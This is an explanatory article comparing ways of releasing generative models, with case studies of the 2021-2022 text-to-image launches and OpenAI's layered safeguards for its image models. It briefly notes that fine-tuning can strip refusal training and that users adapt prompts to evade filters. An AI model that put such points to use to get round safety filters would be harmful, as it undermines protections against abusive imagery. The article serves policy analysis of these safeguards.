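# How to release a powerful generative model: API access, consumer service, licensing to a large company, or open weights

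## What does it mean to release a generative model?

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, audio or video using patterns learned from its training data. Releasing one means letting people outside the organisation that built it use it, study it, alter it or put it into products. Some developers keep the model on their own servers and sell access to other companies, or run a website or app for the public. Others license the model to a large company, or publish it for anyone to download. The choice affects who can misuse the model, who can stop them and who earns the money. Text-to-image models, which make a picture from a written description, allow an unusually direct comparison of these options, because developers released systems of similar ability in all these ways within months of each other in 2021 and 2022.

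### Weights, inference and fine-tuning

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that determine what output it gives for a given input. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers using a large set of examples. The weights are then stored in a file, and anyone with that file, some code and suitable hardware can run the model on new requests, which engineers call inference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading general-purpose model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the file costs almost nothing, so anyone who obtains it gets the product of that spending.

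An open-weight release publishes the model's weights for anyone to download, with or without the training data and code. Many people call this "open source", though that term usually implies more than downloadable weights. Bengio and colleagues, for example, do not count Meta's Llama language models as open source because they come with a restrictive licence and without their training code.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples to change what it does. It takes far less data and computing power than the original training. DreamBooth, a method for image models described in *Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024), needs about three to five photographs of one subject, paired with a caption that contains a unique made-up word and the name of the subject's class, such as "dog". After the extra training, a prompt containing the made-up word produces images of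 that particular dog in whatever scene the prompt describes. Fine-tuning can also undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. This is easiest with published weights, but *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that similar problems arise when a developer lets customers fine-tune a model that stays on its servers.

### From prompt to picture

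Stable Diffusion, Google's Imagen and many other image generators are diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise. In training, the computer adds a random amount of noise to a captioned picture and has a neural network predict that noise. It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error ‖ε − ε̂(z, t, y)‖², where ε is the added noise and ε̂ is the network's prediction from the noisy picture z, the noise level t and the caption y. Early diffusion models worked directly on pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) estimated that training the strongest of these would take a single high-end graphics chip 150 to 1,000 days. Stable Diffusion is based on their method, which first compresses the picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, then adds and removes noise there. With a compression factor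 of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. This matters for release because more people can run a model themselves, once they have the file, if it needs less computation.

To generate a picture, the program starts from a small grid of random noise. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers, which guide a denoising network through layers that link the words to parts of the grid. At each step the network predicts the noise that remains, and the program removes part of it. Most systems make two predictions per step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerate the difference between them. A setting called the guidance scale controls how much they exaggerate it, and so how closely the picture follows the prompt. After the last step, a decoder expands the grid into a full-size image. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt.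 *Diffusion Explainer* (Lee, Hoover and colleagues, 2023) is an interactive display of this process for Stable Diffusion that shows the picture coming closer to the prompt step by step.

### Dual use

None of these steps checks whether the result will hurt anyone. Developers usually add that check as a safety filter, a separate program that blocks requests or outputs it classes as breaking the rules. Filtering is difficult because image generation is a dual-use technology, meaning that the same ability serves both legitimate and harmful ends. A model that can restyle a family photograph as an oil painting has to keep the faces recognisable while it changes everything around them. The same ability can put one of those faces on a naked body. Sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent are called nonconsensual intimate imagery. If the person is a child, the images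 are child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

A filter can look for nudity, but it cannot check for consent, which an image does not show. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) makes this point and adds that filters may also confuse sexual content with nudity that is not sexual. A strict filter will therefore block some legitimate work, and a loose one will let abuse through. The developer's other option is to monitor how people use the model and respond to misuse, but whether it can do so depends on how it released the model. A release's marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what existing tools already make possible, varies from case to case.

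### Six levels of access

Solaiman works at Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts models for download. Her paper arranges the ways of releasing a model along a gradient of six levels, based on systems that developers made public between 2018 and 2022.

In the most closed form of release, nobody outside the developer can use the system. Outsiders can judge such a model only by the samples its developer chooses to show. Google's Imagen began this way. Staged release is the next step toward openness. It widens access in steps, with time between them to look for harm. OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 this way in 2019, publishing four sizes from smallest to largest over nine months while it studied possible harms with outside partners.

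At the two middle levels, people can use the model but cannot copy it. One, which Solaiman calls hosted access, is a finished interface such as Midjourney's chat bot, where a user can do little more than type a request and look at the result. The other is access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send requests to the model. An API can offer extra functions, such as fine-tuning, and the developer can track each customer's activity and limit the number of requests. "Hosted access" can also refer to both levels, because in each the weights stay on the servers of the developer or a partner.

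Further along the scale, a downloadable model comes with its weights but lacks some other component, often the training data, while a fully open model comes with everything. Solaiman's examples of full openness include BLOOM, a multilingual language model that a community of more than 1,000 researchers built in public. Bengio and colleagues, who use a seven-step version of the scale, place BLOOM one step short of the end because its licence forbids certain uses. This small disagreement shows that a licence can forbid uses that technical access makes easy.

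Two of the distinctions in the gradient, staging and gating, differ from the rest because they concern when a model is released and who can use it. A staged model ends up at some other level, as GPT-2 did when it became downloadable. A developer can gate a model through vetted access, which gives early or fuller access only to users whom the developer or a government has approved, whether the model sits on a server or comes as a file. The developer can close the account of a server user who breaks the rules, but it has to trust everyone who receives a file. Meta restricted who could have the weights of its first LLaMA model in 2023, and Kapoor and colleagues cite the episode to show that such restrictions are hard to enforce.

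*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) concludes that "open or closed" is a false dichotomy because release options span a range. Kapoor and colleagues keep the two-way division, calling it "reductive, but useful", because several things change at once when a developer releases the weights. More people can access the model and modify it freely. They can run it on their own machines, so a hospital, for example, can use it on patient records without sending them to anyone. The developer can no longer see what people do with the model or withdraw it. Both descriptions seem right, since access widens by degrees but the developer loses the power to withdraw it at a single point, when outsiders hold copies of the weights.

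### Available and accessible

A model's place on the gradient is a poor guide to how many people will use it in practice. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's availability from its accessibility, which it divides into resourcing (the hardware and money needed to use the model), technical usability (the interfaces and the skill they require) and utility (for instance, whether the model works in the user's language). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was available to anyone who accepted its licence, but running it on one's own premises took at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, at about $25,000 each, even in a compressed form. Running it at its original precision and full input length took twelve, or about $300,000 before the cost of servers.

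ChatGPT, by contrast, has secret weights, but anyone who can type can use it. In a talk on *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (2025), Solaiman recalled that the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck on 1 January 2025 had used ChatGPT to work on his plan, and she attributed this to the interface being easy to use without technical skills. Ease of use attracts both harmless and dangerous users, and millions of queries a day are hard to supervise, even for a company that can read every one of them.

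People can get around the hardware barrier in two ways. They can pay another company to run Llama 3.1 for them, at prices that Solaiman and colleagues give as $5 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $16 per million of output, so only those who want to run the model privately need the chips. They can also use a smaller model, such as a reduced version of the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, which has 8 billion weights and runs on a personal computer.

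### Three questions inside "open or closed"

Much of the confusion about release comes from conflating who holds the weights, who may use the model, and who deals with the end user. Neither "open" nor "closed" describes ChatGPT well, because OpenAI keeps the weights secret but lets almost anyone use the model. The same is true of LLaMA 1, whose weights Meta meant to share with outsiders under restrictions on use.

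The end user is the easiest of the three to overlook. In a consumer service, a website or app that the developer runs for the public, the developer deals with end users directly. When the developer sells API access, end users usually reach the model through another company's software. The developer sees the requests but may know only which company sent them, while that company has the users' names and receives their complaints. Licensing, in which a contract lets a partner company put the model into its own products, separates the developer from end users even more. If the partner also runs the model on its own servers, the developer sees only what the contract requires the partner to report.

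Many people use an open-weight model through a cloud company that has downloaded it and sells access, rather than running it on their own computers. Kapoor and colleagues observe that a dedicated host of this kind knows which models its customers run, so a developer might arrange some monitoring with it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) goes further and treats customer checks by distribution platforms and by companies that build on the model as the main controls left after a release. These checks apply only to people who use the model through such a company, not to those who run a local copy.

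Whoever holds the weights also controls corrections to the model. A company that hosts a model can fix a fault for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but Bengio and colleagues point out that it can't guarantee anyone will switch. Products built on the old version keep its flaws. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users but doesn't affect copies people have already saved.

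The table compares the four main options. "Yes" means that the developer has the power, whether or not it uses that power well.

| Option | Can the developer see use? | Can it refuse a use? | Can it withdraw access? | Can it correct the model? | Who is paid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API | Yes, the requests; often not the person behind them | Yes, by request or by customer | Yes | Yes, for everyone at once | The developer, usually by volume; its customers charge their own users |
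| Consumer service | Yes, account by account | Yes | Yes | Yes, for everyone at once | The developer, through subscriptions, credits or advertising |
| Licence to a partner | Only as far as the contract and the choice of servers allow | Through contract terms, or directly if it runs the model itself | By ending the contract; hard to verify if the partner holds the weights | Yes if it runs the model; otherwise the partner must install the change | The partner, from its customers; the developer, through a fee or a share |
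| Open weights | No, unless a hosting company cooperates | No; it can only sue over breaches of the licence | No; it can stop new downloads from its own page, but copies remain | Only by publishing a new version, which users may ignore | Hosts and makers of applications; the developer only if it sells services or commercial licences |

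## How were the text-to-image models of 2021 and 2022 released?

OpenAI announced its text-to-image model DALL-E in January 2021 but did not give the public access to it. By November 2022, anyone could use its successor on a website, other companies could build that successor into their products, and anyone with a good graphics card could download a comparable model and run it at home. The developers made very different decisions about access, even though they had read one another's papers and some had trained on data from the same source.

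### DALL-E and its imitations

The first DALL-E produces a picture much as a language model produces a sentence, one token at a time. An encoder converts each training image into a 32 by 32 grid of tokens, each with 8,192 possible values. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, learns to predict these tokens from the caption. To make a picture, the transformer fills a grid with tokens and a decoder turns the grid into pixels. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021) describes the method and a model with 12 billion weights, trained on 250 million pairs of images and text.

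OpenAI did not publish DALL-E's weights or offer the model as a service, but it did publish the weights of CLIP, a companion model that scores how well a caption fits an image. DALL-E had no users until April 2022, according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E is Now Available to Everyone* (2022).

Other developers built their own versions from the published description. The best known was DALL-E mini. As *RenAIssance* (2023) explains, it kept the general structure of DALL-E but used two models that were already public. VQGAN converted images to tokens and back, and the language model BART read the prompt and predicted the image tokens. The developers trained DALL-E mini on unfiltered data from the internet and let anyone try it on Hugging Face's website. It became popular in mid-2022, largely for its comic pictures. That June, OpenAI asked the developers to change the name, and they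 renamed it Craiyon.

Researchers also had to use imitations of models whose weights were withheld. *Food-500 Cap* (2023), which tests how well models handle detailed descriptions of food, used two public re-implementations of DALL-E because OpenAI had not released the original's weights. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), a Google paper, lists scores for three imitations of DALL-E on a test that automatically captions each generated picture and compares the caption with the original prompt. On one measure of agreement, the three scored 20.2, 38.7 and 48.0. These scores vary so much that a result for one imitation is a poor guide to the others, let alone to the original DALL-E.

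### OpenAI widens access to DALL-E 2

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022. It used diffusion, and its pictures were larger and more realistic than DALL-E's. OpenAI first gave access to 200 artists, researchers and other people it trusted. Like GPT-2's, the release was staged, but OpenAI let in more people at each stage instead of publishing larger versions of the model, so it could still have withdrawn access.

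OpenAI called its gradual release of DALL·E 2 "phased deployment based on learning". It explained on its product page, *DALL·E 2*, that it added users slowly as it learned about the model's abilities and limits and gained confidence in its safety systems. On 18 May 2022, *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) announced that OpenAI would start admitting up to 1,000 people a week from its waitlist. OpenAI asked early users not to share photorealistic images that included faces.

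Jang also reported that users had made more than 3 million images. Fewer than 0.05% of those downloaded or shared publicly had been flagged as possible breaches of the rules, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flags, which is at most one confirmed breach in about 6,700 images. The rate is low, but OpenAI had picked many of these users itself, and all of them could lose their accounts for breaking the rules. The count also leaves out images that nobody downloaded or shared.

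On 20 July 2022, OpenAI announced that it would invite a million people from the waitlist over the following weeks. At the earlier rate of 1,000 people a week, this would have taken 19 years. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) lists the new terms: users received free credits each month, could buy more, and could sell the images they made, including those from the preview. The company said that it had first used lessons from the preview to improve its safety systems, including the filters. Michigan Public (2022) reported on the same day that it was unclear whether DALL-E would ever be fully available to the public.

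### Google publishes papers and keeps the models

While OpenAI was admitting its first thousands of users, Google published papers on two text-to-image models but did not release either model. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) introduced Imagen in May. The paper on Parti, which predicts image tokens as the first DALL-E did, followed in June.

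Imagen and Parti both seem to have been at least as good as DALL-E 2. Researchers often compare image generators by their Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). They run generated and real pictures through an image-recognition network and calculate how much the statistics of its internal measurements differ between the two sets. A lower score is better. On a standard collection of captioned photographs, DALL-E 2 scored 10.39, Imagen 7.27 and Parti 7.23. Human raters also preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2 on 200 difficult prompts that Google's team had compiled.

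FID is a crude measure. Parti's developers searched their training data for real photographs that matched the prompts, and those photographs scored 17.97, worse than the images Parti generated, because the search often returned the same picture for similar prompts. Still, the scores and the human ratings make it unlikely that Google withheld Imagen because it was worse than its rival.

Saharia and colleagues at Google decided not to release Imagen's code or a public demonstration, partly because people could use such models to harass others and spread misinformation. They were also concerned about bias and about the training data, which consisted of about 460 million pairs of images and text from Google's internal collections and about 400 million from LAION-400M, a public dataset of captioned images from the web. An outside audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes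 in LAION-400M, and the researchers cited this finding when they judged Imagen "not suitable for public use at this time".

Imagen was particularly weak at pictures of people. Raters who saw an Imagen picture next to a real photograph judged Imagen's more realistic 39.5% of the time, and 43.9% of the time when prompts about people were excluded. A small internal assessment found that Imagen tended to depict people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes.

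Parti's developers had similar worries. They considered its pictures good enough to pass for real photographs, which made deepfakes an obvious danger. They had filtered sexual and other unsuitable images out of their main training data, then added LAION-400M later in training. This improved the model but also caused it to produce unsuitable images in some contexts. These concerns contributed, they wrote, to "our decision not to release our models, code or data at this time". They did publish example pictures, often with animals in place of people, and the 1,600 prompts they had written and collected to test the model.

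Neither team said what would have to change before Google released its model. Parti's developers planned to work on filters for prompts and outputs, and Saharia and colleagues promised a framework that "balances the value of external auditing with the risks of unrestricted open-access". OpenAI was already trying such remedies on a service with real users. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a technique that OpenAI applied when a prompt mentioned a person without specifying race or gender. In the company's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. The two companies recognised much the same problems, but OpenAI thought it could work on them while a limited number of people used the model. Google may also have had commercial reasons for caution, which the two papers do not discuss.

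### Midjourney opens to the public

Midjourney, a San Francisco company that calls itself an independent research lab, ran its image generator through Discord, a chat platform. A user typed a command and a description, and a bot replied with four pictures. Midjourney opened its Discord server in March 2022 and began an open beta, a public test of an unfinished product, on 12 July.

From then on, people could use Midjourney without joining a waitlist like OpenAI's. The company kept the weights on its own servers and periodically replaced the model. It began testing a third version on 25 July and a fourth in November. The results were already good enough for professional use. *The Economist* had put a Midjourney picture on its cover in June, and that summer another won the digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair, whose judges did not know that Midjourney used AI.

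### Stable Diffusion: researchers first, then everyone

Stability AI, a start-up led by the former hedge fund employee Emad Mostaque, took the most open approach with Stable Diffusion. Patrick Esser of the software company Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the work on the model, which built on the latent diffusion method that Rombach had helped develop.

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in two stages. On 10 August 2022, *Stable Diffusion, generative AI tool, now available in public release* (Kirn, 2022) reported that the code was on GitHub and that academic researchers could get access. Just over a thousand researchers received the model that week, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022), and they needed permission to download the weights from Hugging Face. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* reported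 that more than 10,000 beta testers were also using the model to make 1.7 million images a day.

On 22 August, after a 12-day research stage, Stability AI and its partners put the weights online for everyone. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes this stage as preparation for "a safe and ethical release", using beta test data and comments from the community. But the company had already promised a public release "soon" when it gave researchers the model, so the researchers' findings could more easily affect how it published the weights than whether it did.

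The final Stable Diffusion model needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming PCs had, and its licence allowed commercial use. Alongside the open weights, Stability AI launched a consumer website, DreamStudio, for people who did not want to install anything, and said that an API would follow shortly. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) likened the model to DALL-E but saw the release of the weights as the crucial difference, writing that "they released the whole thing".

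Stability AI justified publishing the model mainly by the benefits of wide access. Mostaque spoke of "democratizing image generation", and the company wanted other developers to build on the model and researchers to be able to reproduce its work. Critics were already worried about misuse, and ETCentric cited a warning from the technology site TechCrunch that bad actors could train the model on objectionable material.

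Stable Diffusion also drew on work by developers who had kept their models private. In its launch announcement, Stability AI credited insights from DALL-E 2 and Imagen but did not say how much they contributed. OpenAI helped more directly by publishing CLIP. Stable Diffusion's core training data was LAION-Aesthetics, a subset of LAION-5B selected with a CLIP-based model that estimated how beautiful each image was. LAION had also compiled a smaller dataset, and its contents were one reason Google's researchers kept Imagen private. An audit of that dataset does not necessarily apply to LAION-Aesthetics, but both came from the web, and Stability AI did not treat that as a reason to withhold its model.

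The table puts the releases in order.

| Model | Date | Who could use it | Stated reason | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E | January 2021 | Nobody outside OpenAI | Presented as research | Imitations by other developers; DALL-E 2 |
| DALL-E 2, preview | April 2022 | 200 trusted users; up to 1,000 more a week from 18 May | To learn about the model's abilities and limits | Beta in July |
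| Imagen | May 2022 | Nobody outside Google | Misuse, social bias and unsuitable training data | Google offered Imagen 2 in December 2023 |
| Parti | June 2022 | Nobody outside Google | Deepfakes, bias and unsuitable images | Google's later public models carried the Imagen name |
| Craiyon | Popular from mid-2022 | Anyone, on a website | An open alternative to DALL-E | Change of name at OpenAI's request |
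| Midjourney | 12 July 2022 | Anyone, through Discord | A public test of a product in development | New versions in July and November |
| DALL-E 2, beta | 20 July 2022 | A million people invited from the waitlist | Lessons from the preview and better safety systems | End of the waitlist |
| Stable Diffusion, first stage | 10 August 2022 | Just over 1,000 researchers, besides beta testers | To prepare a safe public release | Public release 12 days later |
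| Stable Diffusion, public release | 22 August 2022 | Anyone, by download or through DreamStudio | Wide access, and a base for other developers | API and later versions |
| DALL-E 2, no waitlist | 28 September 2022 | Anyone who signed up | Improved safety systems | API on 3 November |

### Why did OpenAI end the waitlist?

OpenAI removed the DALL-E 2 waitlist on 28 September 2022, five weeks after the public release of Stable Diffusion and eleven weeks after Midjourney's open beta. It said that more than 1.5 million people were using the model to make over 2 million images a day. (The timeline at the end of the announcement puts the preview in March and the beta in June, each a month earlier than the posts that OpenAI published at the time.)

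In *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), OpenAI wrote that it could widen access because it had improved its safety systems over the previous months, making its filters more robust and building new ways to detect and respond to misuse. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022) and PetaPixel repeated this explanation from OpenAI's announcement, so their reports do not confirm it.

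The main evidence that competition influenced OpenAI's decision to end the DALL-E 2 waitlist is the timing. In September, people still waiting for access could join Midjourney in a few minutes or download Stable Diffusion, so OpenAI risked losing customers each week it kept the waitlist. VentureBeat mentioned these more accessible rivals when it reported the end of the waitlist, but it did not quote anyone at OpenAI saying that the rivals had influenced the decision.

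The earlier steps fit this account less well. At up to 1,000 people a week, OpenAI could have admitted only about 9,000 from the waitlist between 18 May and 20 July. It then announced that it would invite a million, by far the largest proportional increase in access, a month before Stable Diffusion's weights became public. Midjourney had opened only eight days before the announcement, which left little time to plan such a large expansion in response, though OpenAI may have anticipated competitors. Jang had also written in May, before either rival opened to the public, that OpenAI hoped to admit people faster as it gained confidence, and by September it was well into that expansion.

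OpenAI's own explanation is also hard to check, because the company never announced a standard that its safety systems had to meet before it would admit everyone, such as a maximum rate of harmful images that got past the filters. Its September announcement does not update the violation figures from May. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the systems became good enough in late September, had been good enough in August, or still were not good enough.

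Competition from Stable Diffusion may have both given OpenAI a commercial reason to drop DALL-E 2's waitlist and weakened the safety reason for keeping it. Once anyone could download Stable Diffusion, keeping someone off DALL-E 2 no longer kept them from using a capable image generator. Opening DALL-E 2 therefore added less risk than before, even if its filters had not improved. Server capacity is another possible factor, since companies often use waitlists to limit demand, although OpenAI's posts do not mention it.

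OpenAI had planned to widen access and had mostly done so before Stable Diffusion came out. Competition may well have brought forward the last step, on 28 September, but the dates alone cannot establish that. Internal records of when and why the company chose that date might settle the question, as might a release standard published in advance, but OpenAI's announcements contain neither.

The effects of opening access are easier to see in OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (3 November 2022), which reported more than 3 million users and over 4 million images a day, twice the September figures. That day, OpenAI opened the API to all its API customers after testing it with a few companies, including Microsoft. However, the number of users is a poor guide to how many images a model produces. Stable Diffusion's roughly 10,000 beta testers each made about 170 images a day in August,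 while DALL-E 2's users averaged between one and two.

### Where the models stand in late 2026

OpenAI still keeps its image models on its own servers. In October 2023 it published the *DALL·E 3 system card*, an account of its risk testing, and in March 2025 it replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT with a new series, GPT Image. The latest version, GPT Image 2.6, came out on 4 November 2026. Midjourney also remains a hosted service, now with a website as well as the Discord bot, and released version 8.2 in July 2026. Google eventually let the public use its models as hosted services. It offered Imagen 2 in December 2023 and two further versions by May 2025, but has since discontinued the series. Stability AI continued to publish weights, including those of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, but on stricter terms. By April 2025 it required businesses with more than $1 million in annual revenue to buy a licence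 to use its models in commercial products.

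## What can a developer control when the model stays on its own servers?

OpenAI began selling access to its language model GPT-3 through an API in June 2020. It had published the weights of GPT-2 the year before, and in the post announcing the API, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for now keeping a model on its own servers. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so expensive to run that hardly anyone except larger companies could have used the weights, whereas smaller businesses could use an API. OpenAI could also respond to misuse, because it could start with a few customers and adjust access as it learned. A developer can't adjust access to a model that people have already downloaded.

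All three reasons favoured the same choice, so we cannot tell from the decision how OpenAI weighed safety against revenue. The cost argument has weakened since 2020 because cloud companies now sell access to open-weight models that few of their customers could run themselves. The misuse argument still holds in principle, but its strength depends on what a company can do with a request that reaches its servers.

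### Lending the tool and keeping the file

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) treats the GPT-3 API as an early example of a general method for deploying AI. Model weights are information that people can copy and study, but they are also a tool that people can use to write an essay or sort social media posts. A developer that thinks of the weights only as information has to decide which parts to publish, and Shevlane argues that no selection allows the harmless uses without the harmful ones.

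Microsoft researchers published the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could run the whole chatbot.

Structured access lets people use a model without giving them the information they would need to rebuild it. Shevlane compares it to laboratories that print DNA to order. The customer receives the DNA, but the laboratory keeps the machine and can screen each order for signs that someone wants to make a weapon.

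Some controls govern how the model is used. To keep a language model from giving medical diagnoses, a company could remove medical text from the training data, or vet its customers and turn away anyone who plans to use the model for diagnosis. Other controls stop users from altering the model or building their own version. Shevlane considers both kinds necessary, because a user who can retrain a model can remove any restrictions its developer built in. Developers can also try to protect a model that runs on customers' machines, for example by encrypting the weights, but he calls this "an uphill struggle".

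### One request, from login to ban

One of OpenAI's test prompts for DALL-E 3 asked for an image of the basketball player LeBron James as a jockey in the Kentucky Derby. OpenAI can intervene at several points while handling a request like this.

Users need an account, so the developer can decide whom to admit. Before the DALL-E 2 preview, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for ways to make the system fail or cause harm, a practice called red teaming. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), one of the red team's main suggestions was to admit only trusted users at first, and OpenAI followed it.

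An account also lets the company limit how much each person uses the model. DALL-E 2's early users could make 50 images a day. Michigan Public attributed this to the load on OpenAI's servers, but such a limit also slows anyone trying to produce abusive images in bulk. A company that charges for use usually has payment details too, which are harder to replace than an email address.

The company can then check the prompt. When DALL-E 3 ran in ChatGPT, the chatbot could refuse the request, a separate classifier looked for messages that broke the rules, and blocklists contained forbidden terms. ChatGPT also rewrote prompts before passing them to DALL-E 3. It removed the names of public figures and described branded objects in generic terms, so the request for James became a request for "a professional basketball player as a jockey", and the user got a picture of an anonymous player instead of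 a refusal. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* called this rewriting "a stealth moderation system".

OpenAI tested these measures with 500 prompts that GPT-4 had written to request public figures. An early version of DALL-E 3 produced a recognisable public figure in 2.5% of the images, and the version it launched produced none. OpenAI then tried 500 prompts from real users in an early trial, chosen because they were likely to produce public figures, and about 0.7% still did. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of these prompts, the image system refused another 29.0%, and the rest led to pictures without public figures. The test with synthetic prompts therefore slightly overstated how well the safeguards worked. The refusal figures do not distinguish requests that broke the rules from requests that only looked as if they might.

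### What the model has learned to draw

If a prompt gets through, the result depends on what the model learned in training. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company removed violent and sexual images from DALL-E 2's training data so that the model would be worse at producing them. For each category, OpenAI collected a few hundred images to remove and to keep, and trained a classifier on them. People then labelled more images that the classifier found difficult, and OpenAI ran the improved classifier on the whole dataset. It set the classifier to remove doubtful images, reasoning that it could train the model on more data later but would struggle to remove what the model had already learned.

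The filter removed about 5% of hundreds of millions of images, and most of what it removed did not break OpenAI's rules. It also changed how the model depicted people. OpenAI compared two versions of an earlier image model, GLIDE, trained on filtered and unfiltered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the version trained on unfiltered data produced more images of men than of women, while the version trained on filtered data produced almost only men. The filter had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% but of "man" by only 6%, probably because the web contains more sexualised pictures of women. The classifier itself may also have been biased.

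OpenAI corrected for this by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. If a second classifier estimated that an image was four times as likely to come from the unfiltered data as from the filtered data, the image got four times the weight. After this correction, the frequencies of both words were within about 1% of their original values.

The correction did not remove the bias in the original data. The red team and OpenAI still found that DALL-E 2 tended to draw white men by default, sexualise women and reinforce racial stereotypes, as Machine Learning Times reported. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the worst material, partly to keep more pictures of women.

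The company also wanted to stop the model from reproducing its training images, which could infringe copyright or expose private photographs. When the company tested the model on 50,000 captions from the training data, it found a few hundred copies, nearly all of simple graphics that appeared in the data many times with slight variations. Removing near-duplicates cut the dataset by almost a quarter. A model trained on the rest produced no copies in the same test, and human raters slightly preferred its images to the original model's.

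A developer can filter and deduplicate training data whether or not it later publishes the model. But if it keeps the weights private, users cannot retrain the model on the images it left out.

### Checking the picture and the person

A developer can use another program to check each picture before the user sees it. DALL-E 3's output classifier checked for "racy" images, meaning those with nudity or sexual content. Early versions often missed pictures in which only a small area was offensive. To improve the classifier, OpenAI took harmless pictures and pasted a racy image over a fifth of each one. It also made matching examples with harmless patches, so that the classifier could not succeed just by detecting a pasted patch.

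After this and other changes, including checking three sections of each picture, the classifier detected 50 of the 64 racy images in a difficult test set, up from one. On another test set, the share of harmless images it wrongly flagged fell from 22.3% to 10.4%, while it still detected about 88% of the racy ones. If the classifier flagged a picture, the system could also rerun the prompt and steer the denoising process away from racy results.

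A developer can add a mark to an approved picture to show where it came from. ChatGPT Images 2.5, which OpenAI released in September 2026, adds C2PA metadata, which records the image's origin, and SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes the watermark as a way to make the record more resilient, since metadata can disappear when someone takes a screenshot or uploads the picture to another site. The marks may help people recognise an image as artificial and trace it to OpenAI's products, but they don't stop anyone from making a harmful image.

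The company also logs each account's requests and can look for patterns that checking one image would miss. OpenAI warned DALL-E 2 users whose prompts broke the rules that repeated attempts could lead to suspension. Jang reported that during the preview, OpenAI deactivated accounts after reviewers confirmed a violation. For its 2026 image models, OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for people seeking help with biological weapons, and suspends some accounts when it finds a continuing pattern.

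Finally, the company can change the rules or replace the model for everyone. OpenAI first asked DALL-E 2 users not to share realistic faces. To prevent imitation of real people, it then began to reject uploaded photographs that contained realistic faces, along with attempts to depict celebrities and politicians. Once these protections were in place, The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* reported, users could create and share faces of people who did not exist. OpenAI had this kind of adjustment in mind in 2020, and it could have reversed the decision if the protections had failed.

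### How much gets through?

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a test that used prompts written to produce forbidden images. The model made 3,112 images, and an automated grader judged that 685 of them broke the rules. OpenAI's prompt check would have stopped 529 of these, and its image check would have stopped 598. Together they would have stopped 658, or 96.1%, leaving 27 that a user would have seen.

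If the two checks had made their mistakes independently, about 20 images would have got past both. In fact 27 did, which is weak evidence that the checks tend to miss the same images. A developer who adds a second filter may therefore gain less protection than the filters' separate error rates would imply.

Images 2.0 also has a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons about a request before it draws. In this mode the checks caught only 87.5% of forbidden images, but users saw one in almost the same share of all attempts, 0.8% compared with 0.9% without thinking. The model itself turned more of the bad requests into harmless pictures, which left fewer forbidden images for the checks to catch, so a filter's catch rate alone is a poor measure of a system's safety.

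OpenAI reported that 1.09% of adversarial prompts produced a forbidden image with the main Images 2.5 model, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because OpenAI chose the prompts to be difficult, these figures do not measure how often ordinary users see such images. They may also overstate the protection against determined users, who can study a filter and adapt their requests to evade it.

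Ordinary traffic poses a different problem because nearly all requests are innocent. Suppose a service receives 2 million requests a day, of which 0.1%, or 2,000, are abusive. Its filter catches 95% of the abusive requests and blocks 1% of the innocent ones. The filter will stop 1,900 abusive requests and miss 100, but it will also block 19,980 innocent ones. Only 1,900 of the 21,880 blocks, or 8.7%, are correct.

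If a share p of requests are abusive, and the filter catches a share r of these and wrongly blocks a share f of innocent requests, then the share of blocks that are correct is pr / (pr + (1 − p)f). In the table, r stays at 95% while p and f vary.

| Abusive share of requests | Innocent requests wrongly blocked | Abusive requests missed per day | Innocent requests blocked per day | Share of blocks that are correct |
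|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 100 | 19,980 | 8.7% |
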